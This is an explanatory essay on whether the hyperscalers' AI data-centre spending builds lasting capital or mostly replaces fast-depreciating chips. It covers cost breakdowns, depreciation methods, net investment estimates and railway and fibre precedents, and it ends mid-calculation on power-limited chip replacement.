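# AI infrastructure spending: productive capital or a depleting input?

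## What AI infrastructure spending buys, and what makes an asset capital

AI infrastructure is the physical equipment that developers use to train AI models and run them for customers. It consists of specialised chips, the servers that hold them, the data centres that house the servers, and the cabling, cooling and power that keep everything running. Four American companies spend the most on it: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, the parent of Google. The industry calls them hyperscalers because they run data centres at the largest scale.

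Economists and investors disagree about how much AI infrastructure spending builds a lasting stock of productive capital and how much pays for things that companies will soon have to buy again. A railway and the coal for its engines both cost a lot, but the railway carries trains for generations, while its owner has to buy more coal every week. AI chips fall between the two. They work for years, but better ones keep arriving, so an owner who wants to keep up has to keep buying.

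### The scale of the spending

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of the four companies' quarterly results, puts their combined guidance for 2026 capital expenditure (capex, the money a company spends on long-lived assets) at $720–740 billion as of late October. In January the total was a little over $640 billion.

| Company | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
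|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The 2026 total is nearly three times the 2024 level, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts spending in the first three quarters of 2025 at more than $275 billion, for a somewhat wider group of companies that includes Oracle and Tesla. In the same months of 2026, the four hyperscalers alone spent more than $515 billion. Amazon and Alphabet have told investors to expect higher spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of a trillion dollars is likely that year.

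Other totals are larger because they cover more. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put the 2026 total for five companies at up to $828 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, cited a Bloomberg count of more than $3 trillion that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have promised to pay for data centres, leases and energy. Those promises run over many years, so the total is not comparable to an annual capex figure.

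Capex is a rough measure of AI infrastructure. Some of it has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter. Some of the increase in capex also reflects higher prices rather than more equipment. Microsoft told investors in July 2026 that more expensive components had added to its spending. Capex also leaves out some infrastructure. Meta is funding only a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will use them under leases that start in 2028 and 2029.

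Lease accounting can also change reported capex without any change in what a company plans to build or rent. In July 2026 Microsoft lowered its capex figure for the year from $190 billion to about $175 billion, CFO Dive reported, because it now assumes that its data centres and offices last 25 years instead of 15. Its investment plans did not change. Microsoft's capex includes finance leases, which resemble purchases, but not operating leases, which resemble ordinary rent. Under American accounting rules, a lease that covers most of a building's life generally counts as a finance lease, while one that covers less of it can count as an operating lease. With a longer assumed life, more of Microsoft's future leases count as operating leases and are left out of capex.

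### What the money buys

Carpinelli and her co-authors, economists at the Bank of Italy, estimated the cost of installing one rack of current AI hardware in the United States. The rack, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, takes up less than a square metre of floor and contains 72 AI chips (GPUs) and 36 conventional processors. They averaged estimates from several industry sources, so the figures are approximate, especially the smaller ones. The last column adds the period over which owners typically spread such costs in their accounts.

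| Part | Cost per rack | Share | Typical life in company accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server rack, chips included | $3.00 million | 67% | About 6 years |
| Electrical systems | $0.53 million | 12% | Within a range of 7 to 40 years |
| Cooling and ventilation | $0.38 million | 8% | Within a range of 7 to 40 years |
| Building | $0.24 million | 5% | 25 years at Microsoft, up to 40 at Alphabet |
| Land | $0.12 million | 3% | No limit |
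| Other | $0.24 million | 5% | Mixed |
| Total | $4.50 million | 100% | |

The useful lives are the companies' own figures. On its October 2026 earnings call, which Fitzgerald quotes, Alphabet gave six years for servers and networking equipment and seven to 40 years for data centres. It did not break down the data-centre range, but chillers and transformers normally fall towards the lower end and the building's shell towards the upper end.

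The table doesn't list networking separately. Some networking hardware is inside the rack, and the estimate may omit some of the separate hardware that links racks together. It also leaves out power stations, because Carpinelli and colleagues assume that the operator buys its electricity. A company that builds its own power station adds an asset that can run for decades, which would shift its mix of assets towards longer-lived ones.

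The companies' own spending figures fit the rack estimate fairly well. Alphabet put about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking, and 35% into data centres. Microsoft said that roughly two thirds of its capex in the three months to June 2026 went on short-lived assets, mainly processors of both kinds. That share was up from about half in the three months to September 2025, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025).

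Chips make up a larger share of spending over time than they do of the initial outlay. Suppose an owner replaces the rack every six years at an unchanged price, and the rest of the installation, the shell, lasts for 24. The owner buys four racks for a total of $12 million and one shell for $1.5 million, so the racks' share of spending rises from two thirds at the start to nearly nine tenths over the full period. This assumes no further spending on the shell, which may need new wiring and cooling before it can take a later generation of rack, but the chips' share would very likely rise even with those upgrades.

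### Stocks, flows and the one-year rule

A stock is a quantity that exists at a given moment, such as the number of chips in a data centre. A flow is a quantity per unit of time, such as the calculations those chips perform in an hour. Compute, in the sense of processing delivered over a period, is a flow. It comes from a stock of hardware, and nobody can save unused processing time for later.

Under the System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring GDP, fixed capital is the stock of produced assets that producers use repeatedly or continuously for more than a year. An intermediate input is a good or service that producers use up within the accounting period, like flour in a bakery. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) apply the same durability test to the money a firm spends on reorganising how it works. They count that spending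 as investment because it brings benefits in later periods.

By this rule, an AI server is clearly capital, and the electricity that runs it is an intermediate input. Carpinelli and her co-authors estimate that electricity costs about $105,000 a year for the whole rack, or roughly a fifth of the rack's price over six years. Because electricity is such a small part of the spending, anyone who compares AI spending to fuel must mean the chips.

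But the rule sets only a minimum lifespan, so statisticians count both a server that lasts three years and a railway embankment that lasts a hundred and fifty as capital. The classification doesn't measure how much lasting value a dollar spent on either one adds.

### Three lives of one chip

How long an AI chip lasts depends on which of three things "last" means, and much of the public argument conflates them. Each of the 72 chips in the Nvidia rack accounts for about $42,000 of the rack's price.

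Its physical life lasts until it stops working, which may happen because of heat, failed memory or a broken connection. Until then, it performs the same calculations as on its first day.

The chip's economic life is how long it earns enough, in either a loose or a strict sense. In the loose sense, it only has to cover its running costs. The Bank of Italy economists estimate these, including electricity and maintenance, at $190,000 a year for the rack, or about 30 cents an hour for each chip. The chip is worth running as long as someone will pay more than that. In the strict sense, it must also recover its $42,000 purchase cost. Over six years of continuous use, that means earning an average of about $1.10 an hour, including running costs. If the chip has only three good years, it must earn nearly $1.90 an hour. Neither figure includes a return on the money invested or a share of the building's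 cost.

The gap between 30 cents and $1.10 explains how two people can reach opposite conclusions about the same old chip and both be right. The chip may still be busy and cover its bills, yet never earn back what it cost.

An asset's accounting life, which companies call its useful life, is the period over which the owner spreads its cost in the books. Managers choose this period within limits that auditors enforce, and they can change it. At the start of 2023, Alphabet raised the accounting life of its servers from four years to six. Converge Digest reported that this change, together with a smaller one for some network equipment, cut depreciation by $988 million and added $770 million to net income in one quarter, though the servers were the same. Investors now openly disagree about whether six years is realistic for AI chips.

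### Wear, obsolescence and depreciation

Assets lose value through wear and obsolescence. Wear is damage from use and age that reduces what a machine can do. A machine becomes obsolete when something better is available, which makes its work worth less even though the machine itself has not changed.

If a chip rents for $4 an hour and a new model does twice as much work for the same price, customers will pay no more than $2 an hour for the old chip, even though it runs as well as before. If both models draw the same power, the old one also uses twice the electricity for each unit of work, so its margin shrinks by a larger percentage than its price. Obsolescence works through the market, so it depends on the supply of better chips. While new chips are scarce, old ones can hold their price for longer than a comparison of speeds would suggest. Microsoft said in July 2026 that demand for its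 cloud still exceeded its capacity.

Carpinelli and colleagues see both obsolescence and wear in AI hardware, since more powerful and efficient chips arrive continually and extreme heat may raise failure rates. They also note that chips could stay useful longer because owners can move older ones to less demanding tasks and progress in basic chip technology has slowed. The two kinds of loss differ for society as a whole. Wear reduces the work a chip does, while an obsolete chip can do as much as before and its owner is poorer only because customers have found a better deal elsewhere.

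Economic depreciation is the fall in an asset's value from wear and obsolescence together. Accountants use the word a little differently, for the share of the purchase price that a company charges against its profits each year. Most companies use the straight-line method, which takes an equal amount annually: the cost *C* divided by the life *L*. Economists and statistical agencies more often assume a geometric pattern, in which the asset loses a constant fraction *δ* of its remaining value every year, so that after *t* years it is worth *C*(1 − *δ*)*ᵗ*. For the $42,000 chip, with a six-year life in one case and a loss of one third a year in the other (an illustrative rate, not an estimate), the two methods give these values:

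| Age | Straight-line | Geometric |
|---|---|---|
| New | $42,000 | $42,000 |
| 1 year | $35,000 | $28,000 |
| 2 years | $28,000 | $18,700 |
| 3 years | $21,000 | $12,400 |
| 4 years | $14,000 | $8,300 |
| 5 years | $7,000 | $5,500 |
| 6 years | $0 | $3,700 |

In the first year the geometric loss is $14,000, twice the straight-line charge. By the sixth year the geometric loss is less than $2,000, while the straight-line charge is still $7,000. These differences largely cancel out for a company with an even mix of old and new equipment, but not for one that has just doubled its spending. Most of that company's chips are in their first or second year, so the choice of method matters a lot.

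### Gross and net investment

Gross investment is all spending on new assets. Subtracting the depreciation of existing assets gives net investment, which is the amount by which the capital stock grows.

A firm has ten machines of staggered ages, and each lasts five years. Two wear out every year, so the firm must buy two a year to keep ten. Its gross investment is two machines a year and its net investment is zero. If it buys five in one year, net investment that year is three and the stock grows to thirteen. It then needs an average of 2.6 new machines a year to keep thirteen. If the machines lasted twenty years, the original ten would need only one replacement every two years.

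Alphabet's spending guidance for 2026 centres on $200 billion. If the third quarter's split held all year, about $130 billion would go into equipment with a six-year accounting life, and straight-line depreciation on that equipment would be close to $22 billion a year until 2032. The other $70 billion, depreciated over 25 years, would add less than $3 billion a year. More generally, Carpinelli and her co-authors point out that companies that build data centres to meet a permanent rise in demand also have to keep replacing equipment at a fast pace.

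Timing is one reason it is hard to tell how much AI spending adds capacity and how much replaces old equipment. A firm that bought all ten of its machines last year will have nothing to replace for four more years, then must replace them all at once. Much AI equipment is new, so today's purchases can be mostly additions even if large replacement costs are coming. Company disclosures help little. In the autumn of 2025, Microsoft said the half of its capital spending that went to short-lived assets covered chips for growing demand and replacements for servers at the end of their lives, but did not say how much went to each.

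New machines are also better than the ones they replace. If one new machine does the work of two old ones, the firm can retire two, buy one, and deliver as much computing as before for half the money. But if its rivals are all doubling their capacity, a firm that keeps its own constant falls behind, and it may feel that it has to replace everything early. Whether a purchase counts as replacement or expansion can depend on whether one counts machines, dollars, compute or competitive position.

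### One firm's capital, another firm's expense

Whether the spending counts as capital also depends on who owns the equipment. CoreWeave is a neocloud, a newer kind of company that mainly rents out AI chips. When it buys a rack of chips, the rack is capital, and CoreWeave spreads the cost over several years. It then rents the rack out by the hour, at an October 2025 list price of $756, or $10.50 per chip. A developer that rents one chip for an hour records the $10.50 as an expense, because it has used up the service it bought and owns nothing afterwards.

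CoreWeave owns a stock of chips, and a developer that rents those same chips buys a flow of computing power. Large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have rented much of their computing power in this way, so compute can look much like fuel to them, while to the companies that own the data centres it looks like the output of a factory. Google and Meta own chips and also develop models, so each is both supplier and user, and they record no rent for using their own chips.

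National accountants may classify a rented hour of computing as an intermediate input or as part of an investment in research, depending on what the customer does with it. Bontadini and colleagues argue that the spread of cloud services has made the boundary between current spending and investment ambiguous.

Four views of AI infrastructure spending have grown up around these distinctions:

- The spending builds durable capital, because buildings and power connections serve for decades and older chips go on doing useful work after newer ones arrive.
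- Most of the spending is replacement, or soon will be, because chips dominate the cost and lose their value within a few years.
- Payback matters more than lifespan: a chip that quickly earns back its cost is a good investment even if it is obsolete soon afterwards, so the test is whether its earnings cover its user cost, meaning the return on the money, the depreciation and any change in the chip's price.
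- Compute is used up in making models, so that chip-hours resemble a raw material, and any lasting asset is the trained model, which may itself be out of date within months.

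## The case that the spending builds durable capital

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, wrote on X that its computing hardware is a durable, productive asset that customers are eager to rent, as 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Nvidia made the case at more length when it announced a plan with six investment firms, including BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and KKR, to raise over $500 billion of outside money for AI data centres. It said its chips run almost any kind of model, so if one tenant leaves, another can move in. It also said that every major cloud uses the chips, which widens the market for old ones, and that software updates raise their output after installation. Nvidia's example was the A100, introduced in 2020 and still in commercial use, with customers signing multi-year contracts that the company expects to extend its economic life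 "toward a decade".

Companies can benefit financially from a reputation for owning durable assets. An analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes investors who were unsettled by AI and moved into companies with heavy assets and low obsolescence, such as utilities and pipelines. Technology companies that borrow to build data centres would like the same investors to see them that way. Nvidia also has an interest in claiming that the equipment is durable, because it sells the chips, but it has offered to back its claim. In some deals, it may support the later value of the equipment, for up to 25% of the project. That offer is better evidence than an essay, though it also suggests that some lenders are worried about that value.

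Microsoft bases its case on contracts and software. In January 2026 the analyst Mark Moerdler asked how Microsoft could count on six years of revenue from its servers when its customer contracts ran for only two and a half years on average. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, replied that short office-software subscriptions pull the average down, and that customers have already contracted to use many of Microsoft's AI chips for the chips' entire useful life. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, added that Microsoft uses software to "continuously run even the latest models on the fleet that is aging". In March he called AI spending a long-term investment that pays off through software, according to Morgan Stanley's *Microsoft’s Nadella*.

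The contracts are weaker evidence of durability than they seem. They protect Microsoft by passing the risk of obsolescence to the customer, who will still be paying for a 2026 chip in 2031, however good the newer ones are. That protection depends on the customer's ability to pay, and OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's contracted backlog at the time. The case for durability must therefore rest on what the equipment can still do as it ages.

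### Older chips move to lighter work

Training a frontier model uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so developers want the fastest chips and the fastest links between them. When a better generation arrives, the older chips can move to jobs that small groups of chips can handle, such as inference (running a finished model to answer requests) and fine-tuning (adjusting an existing model with extra training).

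The H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, has already made part of this move. 정 reported that companies now use it for inference, fine-tuning and training small and mid-sized models. In October 2025, Microsoft described its fleet as one pool that serves every stage of a model's life, as well as recommendation engines, databases and streaming. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told analysts that A100s the company had shipped six years earlier were "still running at full utilization", according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Says Its 6-Year Old A100 Chips Are Running At Full Tilt*.

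The accounting scholar Shivaram Rajgopal (2026) objects in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that the fact that old chips still work doesn't prove a company's depreciation is right or its investment earns enough. His objection doesn't refute the narrower claim that a six-year-old chip can still do something people will pay for.

A bigger worry is that the evidence comes from a period of very fast growth, when companies have few old chips to find work for. Suppose a company keeps every chip for six years and doubles the number it buys each year. Chips more than three years old then make up only a ninth of its fleet, and the company should easily find lighter work for them. If purchases level off, that share rises to half. Nobody has yet had to find work for that many old chips, and some of the lighter work may move out of data centres. In October 2026, according to *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call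 Transcript* (2026), Nadella told Microsoft's investors that new laptops could run last year's frontier models.

### Software raises the output of installed chips

A chip's output depends heavily on the programs that run on it. Engineers can group users' requests so that the chip handles many at once, store a model's numbers with fewer digits, or reduce the time the chip spends waiting for data. Each change lets the same hardware process more tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A chip can therefore produce more in its fourth year than in its first.

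Microsoft has reported several such gains:

| Reported | Gain in output | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Over 30% in a quarter | GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, per chip |
| April 2026 | 40% | Most-used models in Copilot, its AI assistant |
| July 2026 | Fourfold since the start of the year | Copilot workloads |
| October 2026 | Over 50% in a quarter | Copilot workloads |

None of these four large figures measures the change in old chips alone. Only the first is per chip, and even that is an average for a fleet that was continually gaining newer chips. Microsoft credited the April gain to work on hardware as well as software, and the later gains may also include new chips and changes to the models.

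If software did add 30% a year to an old chip's output, the chip would do about 2.2 times as much work after three years as when it was new. Society would gain from that, but whether the owner does depends on how much the same software improves newer chips. If it doubles the output of both generations, a new chip that did twice as much work as the old one still will, and customers will still pay only half as much for an hour on the old one. The price of each token will probably fall too. Software improvements are therefore strong evidence that old chips remain useful, but weaker evidence that they hold their market value.

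During a shortage, this distinction hardly matters to the owner. Hood said in July 2026 that when efficiency work freed up capacity, Microsoft sold it within the same quarter. If there were already spare chips, the same work would add to the surplus.

### Buildings and power outlast the chips

A building with a working grid connection is the slowest part of a data centre to get and one of the longest-lasting. Hood told investors in January that Microsoft has to secure land, power and facilities before it can install processors, and that its big sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin take several years to deliver. In the autumn of 2025 the company was short of space and power rather than chips, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*.

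Reusing a site also makes the next set of chips cheaper to install. On the Bank of Italy economists' figures, a $3 million rack needs $1.5 million of land, building, power and cooling, so an owner who reuses these and replaces the rack at the same price pays a third less than the first time. If the new rack runs hotter and half of the electrical and cooling equipment must be replaced, the total rises to about $3.45 million, still 23% below the original $4.5 million. Building on a new site would also take years, and the delay may cost more than the equipment. A power station built for the site can serve several generations of chips, and if the data centre closes, its owner may be able to sell the electricity to other customers.

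Little of the money goes into long-lived assets such as buildings, which weakens this part of the case. The long-lived share of Microsoft's capital spending had fallen from half to a third by the spring of 2026, and it fell again to about a quarter in the three months to September. Some of that fall is unrelated to how much the company is building. Memory and storage became more expensive, which raised the cost of servers, and since July more of Microsoft's building leases have counted as operating leases, which the total excludes. Even so, a falling share isn't what one would expect if buildings were the main purpose of the spending.

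Hood has used the short life of chips to reassure investors. When Moerdler asked in July what would protect Microsoft if the industry overbuilt, Hood answered that most of the spending goes on processors with short lead times, so the company can slow its purchases, and that it can also delay work on buildings. That is a sensible way to limit losses, but it is also an admission that much of the capital stock will shrink fairly soon if the buying stops.

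### What railways and fibre left behind

In the same July answer, Nadella said that everyone was reading a book called *1873*, and that Microsoft had to "run an efficient railroad". A financial panic in 1873 ruined many American railway companies, but their lines went on carrying freight. Those who see AI infrastructure as durable capital find this precedent reassuring. They argue that even if investors lose money, the country will still have the infrastructure.

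In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy writes that railway track from the 1880s was still worth using in the 1920s, and that locomotives and wagons lasted 20 to 40 years. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two thirds of American railway mileage but still struggled to pay their debts, because most of the benefit went to other people. An Iowa farmer who sent grain to Chicago paid a freight rate but kept any gains from specialising in the best crop for the land or buying machinery that only a large market could justify.

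Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck measured these gains in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (2016). They used the cheapest freight routes between American counties to calculate each county's market access, which is higher when a county can reach many customers cheaply, and then compared changes in access with changes in the value of farmland. They estimated that removing every railway in 1890 would have cut the total value of American farmland by 60%. Because the gain appeared in land prices, it went to landowners, few of whom had paid for the track.

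Hornbeck's later work with Martin Rotemberg, which Kshirsagar cites, found a further gain in manufacturing. Many firms were too small, because they lacked credit or for other reasons, so an extra $100 of labour and materials might have produced $130 of goods. When a railway brought such a firm more customers and it expanded, the economy gained the extra $30 on top of any saving in freight costs. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that American productivity in 1890 would have been about a quarter lower without railways. Both studies estimate the value of the whole network by comparing it with no network, so they don't show whether the last lines built in the boom, which may have had the worst prospects, were worth their cost.

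Electricity followed a similar course. The collapse of Samuel Insull's utility empire in 1932 cost investors more than $2 billion, but power plants and lines from that period ran for 40 to 50 years. Factory owners replaced central steam engines and belts with separate electric motors and rearranged their buildings around the flow of work. They kept most of the resulting gain because utilities charged by the kilowatt-hour.

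WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in 2002 after a rush to lay fibre-optic cable, but much of the cable from the 1990s still carries traffic, and online shops, streaming services and cloud companies used it to grow. The capacity of a fibre strand depends largely on the equipment at each end, so a new owner could raise it many times over without digging up the cable. A data centre is roughly similar, because its owner can replace the chips and keep the building and power supply. However, chips are a large part of the cost of a data centre, whereas a large part of the cost of a long-distance fibre network was the trench and cable, which did not need replacing.

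### Why the AI boom may break the pattern

Kshirsagar doubts that AI will leave anything comparable behind, for two reasons. First, he puts the life of chips at one to three years because of rapid improvement and heavy use. In his example, AI companies fail in 2027 and leave a data centre full of two-year-old H100s. A newcomer who bought them cheaply could not compete with Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, which would still have the cash to buy the newest chips every year. Second, he says better software could sharply reduce the hardware anyone needs, which would make the leftover chips even less valuable.

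His other reason is that the owners may keep the gains. He gives three explanations for why railways, utilities and telephone companies could not. They charged for weight, energy or bandwidth, eventually under rules that limited their rates, and took no share of what customers earned. They couldn't see which farms, factories or websites were doing well, and they found it hard to enter their customers' businesses. These limits are weaker for cloud companies, which can charge for each use of a model without a cap, see which applications attract the most traffic, and sell competing products. Netflix rented Amazon's servers but wrote the software that set it apart, whereas a company that builds on a rented model depends on its supplier for much of what its product can do.

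Of Kshirsagar's two reasons, only the short life of chips counts against durability. The other, that the owners keep the gains, is a complaint about who benefits. As he points out, the investment may well pay for itself even then, and the equipment could still be productive capital. His figure of one to three years for the life of a chip looks too low as a measure of usefulness, since six-year-old A100s are still in use and rents for four-year-old H100s have been rising. However, those rents reflect a shortage that a bust would end.

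A newcomer who bought cheap chips after a bust would probably not use them to train a frontier model, so Kshirsagar is likely right about competition at the top. But the chips could do plenty of other work. Someone who buys a chip for almost nothing in a bankruptcy sale pays only its running costs, about 30 cents an hour, compared with $1.10 for an owner who paid full price. A newer chip with the same original price and running costs would have to do nearly four times as much work per hour to undercut the old one. Universities and small companies could get several good years out of such hardware. Obsolescence might also slow, because chip makers with fewer orders would have less money to spend on better designs. Even so, the chips would be useful for only a few years, whereas buyers of bankrupt railways got decades of use.

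A bust would leave behind skills, software and models as well as equipment. Engineers who have learned to run very large clusters would take that knowledge to other employers, and the software that raised output on today's chips would help on later ones, if its owners shared it. Kshirsagar himself thinks that open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, could serve as the stranded assets of this boom and spread the gains more widely. In a sign of demand for them, Nadella reported in October 2026 that revenue from open-source models on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, had grown tenfold in a year. But those customers were still renting Microsoft's computers, so cheaper models reduce the computer owners' control over prices without eliminating it. The skills and models also come mostly out of research budgets, so they are a return on the AI boom in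 general, and it is doubtful that the spending on chips and buildings should get credit for them.

### What would remain of $100

A rough calculation shows how much of the equipment could be passed on to another owner. It divides $100 in the proportions of the Bank of Italy economists' rack estimate and counts each part at its original price while it remains useful, meaning that somebody will pay more to use it than it costs to run. The servers last six years, the electrical, cooling and other equipment 15, and the building 40. The 15-year figure is an assumption within the range of company accounts. The calculation ignores breakdowns and assumes that the owner buys no replacements.

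| Part | Cost | Assumed life | Useful after 3 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, chips included | $67 | 6 years | $67 | $0 | $0 |
| Electrical, cooling and other equipment | $25 | 15 years | $25 | $25 | $0 |
| Building | $5 | 40 years | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Land | $3 | No limit | $3 | $3 | $3 |
| Total | $100 | | $100 | $33 | $8 |

People mostly argue about the three-year figure, which falls from $100 to $33 on Kshirsagar's view of chips. That argument barely affects the later figures. Even Nvidia expects the A100 to last no more than about a decade, so almost any plausible chip life leaves nothing in the first row after ten years.

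They depend much more on the equipment around the chips. If new racks need so much more power and cooling that owners strip out the old systems within ten years, only $8 is left after ten years. If the electrical systems last 25 years, $20 is left after 20 years. Microsoft's latest split, with three quarters of the money in short-lived assets, would leave about $25 after ten years and $6 after 20. An owner who spent another $10 on a power station that runs for decades would still have $18 of the $110 after 20 years.

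Nearly all of $100 spent on track and rolling stock in the 1880s would still have been in use 20 years later. The share for AI spending is far smaller, but the sums are very large. If all of the four hyperscalers' 2026 spending had this mix of assets, about $240 billion of it would still be useful in 2036 and nearly $60 billion in 2046.

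## The case that most of the spending is replacement

A company can spend a record sum on equipment and still end the year with little more capital than it started with if its existing equipment loses value. Brightman (2026), a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, argues in *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* that this is happening at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. He calls the pattern "capital churn" and estimates that more than half of the four companies' 2026 spending replaces obsolete hardware.

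### Why Brightman gives chips three years

Brightman's argument, which he sums up as "Compute Is Not Capital", starts from the difference between compute, a flow, and capital, a stock. A company that doubles its computing output hasn't necessarily doubled its capital, because it may have just replaced last year's chips with better ones.

Nvidia now brings out a new generation of chips every year, each doing much more work per watt than the last. Brightman says older chips rarely break but become uneconomic because their revenue no longer covers running costs, depreciation and a return on the money invested. He applied this test to the H100, assuming customers rent it for 60% of the hours in a year, its cost is spread over five years and investors require an 8% annual return. Tully (2026) reports in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* that, on these assumptions, the chip made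 a profit of $36,000 in its second year and lost over $4,400 in its fourth.

Brightman concludes that the H100 chip's economic life is closer to three years than five. His estimate depends on a steep fall in H100 rents up to early 2026, which has since partly reversed. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told shareholders that the company's chips and servers last five to six years. If Brightman is right, companies are reporting too little depreciation, as the investor Michael Burry has also argued, and must replace about a third of their equipment every year to maintain capacity. Brightman told Tully that these companies resemble supermarkets restocking their shelves.

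However, the owner may have good reason to keep the chip for much longer than three years, even though it no longer justifies its original price after that point. In its fourth year, the chip still earned about $3,000 more than it cost to run. Tully's figures imply a purchase price of about $32,000, so the fourth-year loss includes roughly $6,500 of depreciation and $1,000 for the return on capital. Brightman acknowledges that such a chip stays in service.

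### How $650 billion becomes $215 billion

Brightman takes Bloomberg's estimate that the four companies will spend $650 billion in 2026 and subtracts a year's depreciation on everything they own. Net investment is about $215 billion if the assets last three years and $125 billion if they last two. Even if they last seven years, net investment is below 60% of gross spending.

The three-year figure is easy to rebuild. The companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, and Brightman's results imply about $400 billion in 2025. He appears to charge a full year's depreciation in the year of purchase, so a third of each year's spending counts against 2026:

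- Depreciation: ($250 billion + $400 billion + $650 billion) ÷ 3 = $433 billion
- Net investment: $650 billion − $433 billion = $217 billion

If equipment lasts two years, the 2024 equipment is already fully depreciated, and half of the other two years' spending counts as depreciation. Depreciation is then $525 billion and net investment is $125 billion.

Two of these choices make net investment look small. The first is charging a full year of depreciation on new equipment, even though companies buy chips throughout the year and the average 2026 purchase will be only six months old at the end of December. The second is assuming the same short life for everything, including buildings.

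The next table shows how much these choices matter. It uses Fitzgerald's more recent totals for the same companies: $155 billion in 2023, about $250 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $730 billion in 2026, the midpoint of October's guidance. The last two rows assume that all four companies split their spending as Alphabet does, with 65% going to servers and networking, and that everything else lasts 15 years.

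| Assumptions | Depreciation in 2026 | Net investment | Net share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year life, Brightman's method | $575 billion | $155 billion | 22% |
| Three-year life, Brightman's method | $465 billion | $265 billion | 36% |
| Three-year life, half a year's charge on new equipment | $370 billion | $360 billion | 49% |
| Three-year life for servers and networking only | $360 billion | $370 billion | 51% |
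| Both changes | $295 billion | $435 billion | 60% |

The last row keeps Brightman's three-year life for chips, but depreciation falls from nearly two thirds of spending to 40%. The true share could be somewhat higher, since Microsoft now puts about three quarters of its capital spending into short-lived assets. Still, Brightman's claim that more than half of the spending is replacement depends on his method as well as on how long chips last.

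Depreciation also differs from spending on replacements. Equipment that turned three in 2026 dates from 2023, when the companies spent $155 billion. Even if they scrapped every machine after three years and replaced it at the original price, replacements would take up only about a fifth of their 2026 budget. The rest of the year's depreciation represents replacement spending that will come later. Equipment bought in 2026 for $730 billion would turn three in 2029. Brightman is therefore more persuasive about what the companies will have to spend in a few years than about what they are buying now.

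### Growth matters as much as lifespan

A low ratio of net to gross investment can come from short-lived equipment or from slow growth in spending. If spending grows at a constant rate, Brightman's method gives these net shares:

| Yearly growth in spending | 2-year life | 3-year life | 7-year life | 40-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 1% | 2% | 6% | 30% |
| 20% | 8% | 16% | 38% | 85% |
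| 60% | 19% | 33% | 63% | 93% |

His spending series grows by about 60% a year in 2025 and 2026, so the bottom row comes close to his results. His seven-year share is a little lower because spending grew more slowly in earlier years. A mature railway with 40-year track and 2% growth would have a net share of 30%, about the same as a company buying three-year chips in a boom. The railway's track is still capital, so a low net share doesn't show that an asset is a depleting input like fuel.

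When spending stops growing, a chip owner's net investment falls to zero much sooner than a railway's. If the four companies spent $730 billion again in 2027 and 2028, their net investment on the three-year method would fall to about $105 billion in 2027 and zero in 2028. They would then be spending $730 billion a year to keep the value of their equipment constant. A railway with 40-year track would keep adding to its capital for decades after its spending levelled off. If AI spending instead reaches $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald expects, net investment would rise slightly, to about $285 billion, but the later replacement bill would also be larger.

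### Computing power can grow while net investment is zero

Suppose a company spends $100 million on chips every year and retires each batch after three years. Its net investment in dollars is zero. If each year's chips do 40% more work per dollar than the previous year's, the company's total computing power still rises by 40% a year and is more than five times as large after five years.

Brightman acknowledges that spending raises compute faster than it builds capital. His dollar figures may be a fair guide to whether shareholders own more valuable equipment, but they are a poor guide to how much more work that equipment can do. A company that replaces a chip with one twice as fast has added capacity even if both cost the same.

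However, more computing power doesn't guarantee more revenue. If the price of computing falls as quickly as output rises, the company in this example earns the same amount every year and its customers get all the benefit. The yearly $100 million would then be much like an operating expense for its shareholders, as Brightman says, even though it would buy a steadily growing supply of computing for everyone else.

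### When electricity is the limit

Brightman argues that limits on power supply encourage companies to replace working chips. In many regions, a new data centre has to wait five to seven years for a grid connection. Krugman says in *Talking With Paul Kedrosky* that Amazon has complained to Oregon's utility regulator that it can't get the power it was promised for three data centres.

Brightman imagines a 50-megawatt data centre that already uses all the power it can get. If a new generation of chips does twice as much work per watt, the owner can double the site's computing capacity on the same electricity by replacing every chip. An old chip becomes a liability because it takes up power that a better one could use. Brightman counts the result as substitution rather than expansion because the site is no bigger, but its output has doubled.

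Whether replacement pays depends on the price of computing. On the Bank of Italy economists' figures, a chip costs about 30 cents an hour to run, or $1.10 with its purchase price spread over six years. Suppose the old chip earns *p* dollars an hour, and a new one does twice the work with the same power. Leaving aside any return on the money invested, the owner gains by replacing the old chip if:

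2*p* − 1.10 > *p* − 0.30, or *p* > 0.80

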